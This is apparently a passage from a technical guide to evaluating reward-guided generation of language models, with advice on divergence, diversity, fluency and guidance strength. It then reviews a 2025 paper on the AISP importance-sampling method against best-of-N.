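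**Divergence, diversity and fluency are worth reporting alongside the score.** For token-level guidance, the KL divergence from the base model is calculated by summing the log-ratios of guided to base probability over the tokens in each response, then averaging over responses. If a search method's output probabilities can't be computed, the base model's average log-probability per token is a rough substitute. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between different methods, because reinforcement learning reached a much higher divergence than best-of-N for the same effect. It is more useful for tracking one method as its settings change. Measuring diversity requires several responses per prompt. Fluency should be judged by readers as well as by a language model's probabilities, since a model can assign high probability to repetitive text.

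The user should plot the guiding reward and the independent judgement together against the strength of guidance, which may be N, 1/β, the weight on the score or the number of search rounds. The plot should continue past the point where the independent judgement peaks. The user should choose the strength on one set of prompts and report results on another.

If quality doesn't improve, the finished responses' scores from the reward model that guided generation help locate the fault. If those scores haven't risen either, the prefix scorer or the search is failing. If they have risen but the independent judge's scores haven't, the reward model is the problem, and a better search would make the output worse.

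### The test applied to AISP

*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called AISP. It adds random noise to the vector from which the base model computes its next-token probabilities, using a different noise vector at each position. In each round, the system generates 32 complete responses and scores them with an ordinary reward model, so it needs no scorer for unfinished responses. It then averages the responses' noise, giving more weight to those with higher rewards, and centres the next round's noise on this average. After 32 rounds, it returns the highest-scoring of all 1,024 responses.

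| Item | AISP |
|---|---|
| Independent judge | Yes, GPT-4, on 100 pairs of responses per setting |
| Equal computation | Yes against best-of-1,024; not stated for the token-level methods |
| Comparison with best-of-N | Yes |
| Comparison with a fine-tuned model | Not in the main results |
| Divergence, diversity, fluency | In part; diversity and coherence are in an appendix |
| Quality plotted against strength | No, only the guiding reward |

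The main results are average rewards for three base models, two datasets and two guiding reward models, UltraRM and Eurus. AISP beat ordinary best-of-N in all twelve settings, and Kanai and colleagues report an improvement of up to about 40%. That percentage means little, because adding a constant to every reward would change it without changing any of the responses.

According to the paper, UltraRM supplied the final scores. If that includes the six settings where Eurus guided generation, a different model scored those outputs from the one that guided them. AISP's lead over best-of-N averaged 0.53 points when UltraRM both guided and scored, and 0.20 when Eurus guided. Over-optimisation would produce a smaller lead under a different scorer, but Eurus may simply be a weaker guide.

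GPT-4's judgments are more reassuring. It preferred AISP in nine settings and best-of-N in one, with two exact ties. AISP's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 5 percentage points on average, and the lead was about the same whichever of the two reward models guided generation. Each setting used only 100 pairs, repeated in three trials, so the average lead is between two and three standard errors above zero. The most likely explanation is a modest but real improvement in the responses.

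The two methods' computation is closely matched, since one round of 32 responses took 7.75 seconds with AISP and 7.68 with best-of-N. But AISP's rounds have to run one after another, which takes about four minutes for a single prompt, while best-of-N could finish sooner with more hardware. Processing several prompts together removes most of this disadvantage. When the prompts in a batch have similar lengths, AISP takes 7.38 seconds per prompt and best-of-N takes 6.83.

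The most serious gap is the missing plot of response quality over the rounds. Kanai and colleagues show UltraRM's score rising over the 32 rounds and expect AISP's lead to widen with more rounds. They also report that the noise changed the most likely next token at about 10% of positions in the early rounds and at more positions later, so the text moved away from the base model as the score rose. Quality is most likely to diverge from the score under these conditions. Having GPT-4 compare the best responses after 4, 8, 16 and 32 rounds would show whether this happened, and would require no new generation if the responses were saved.
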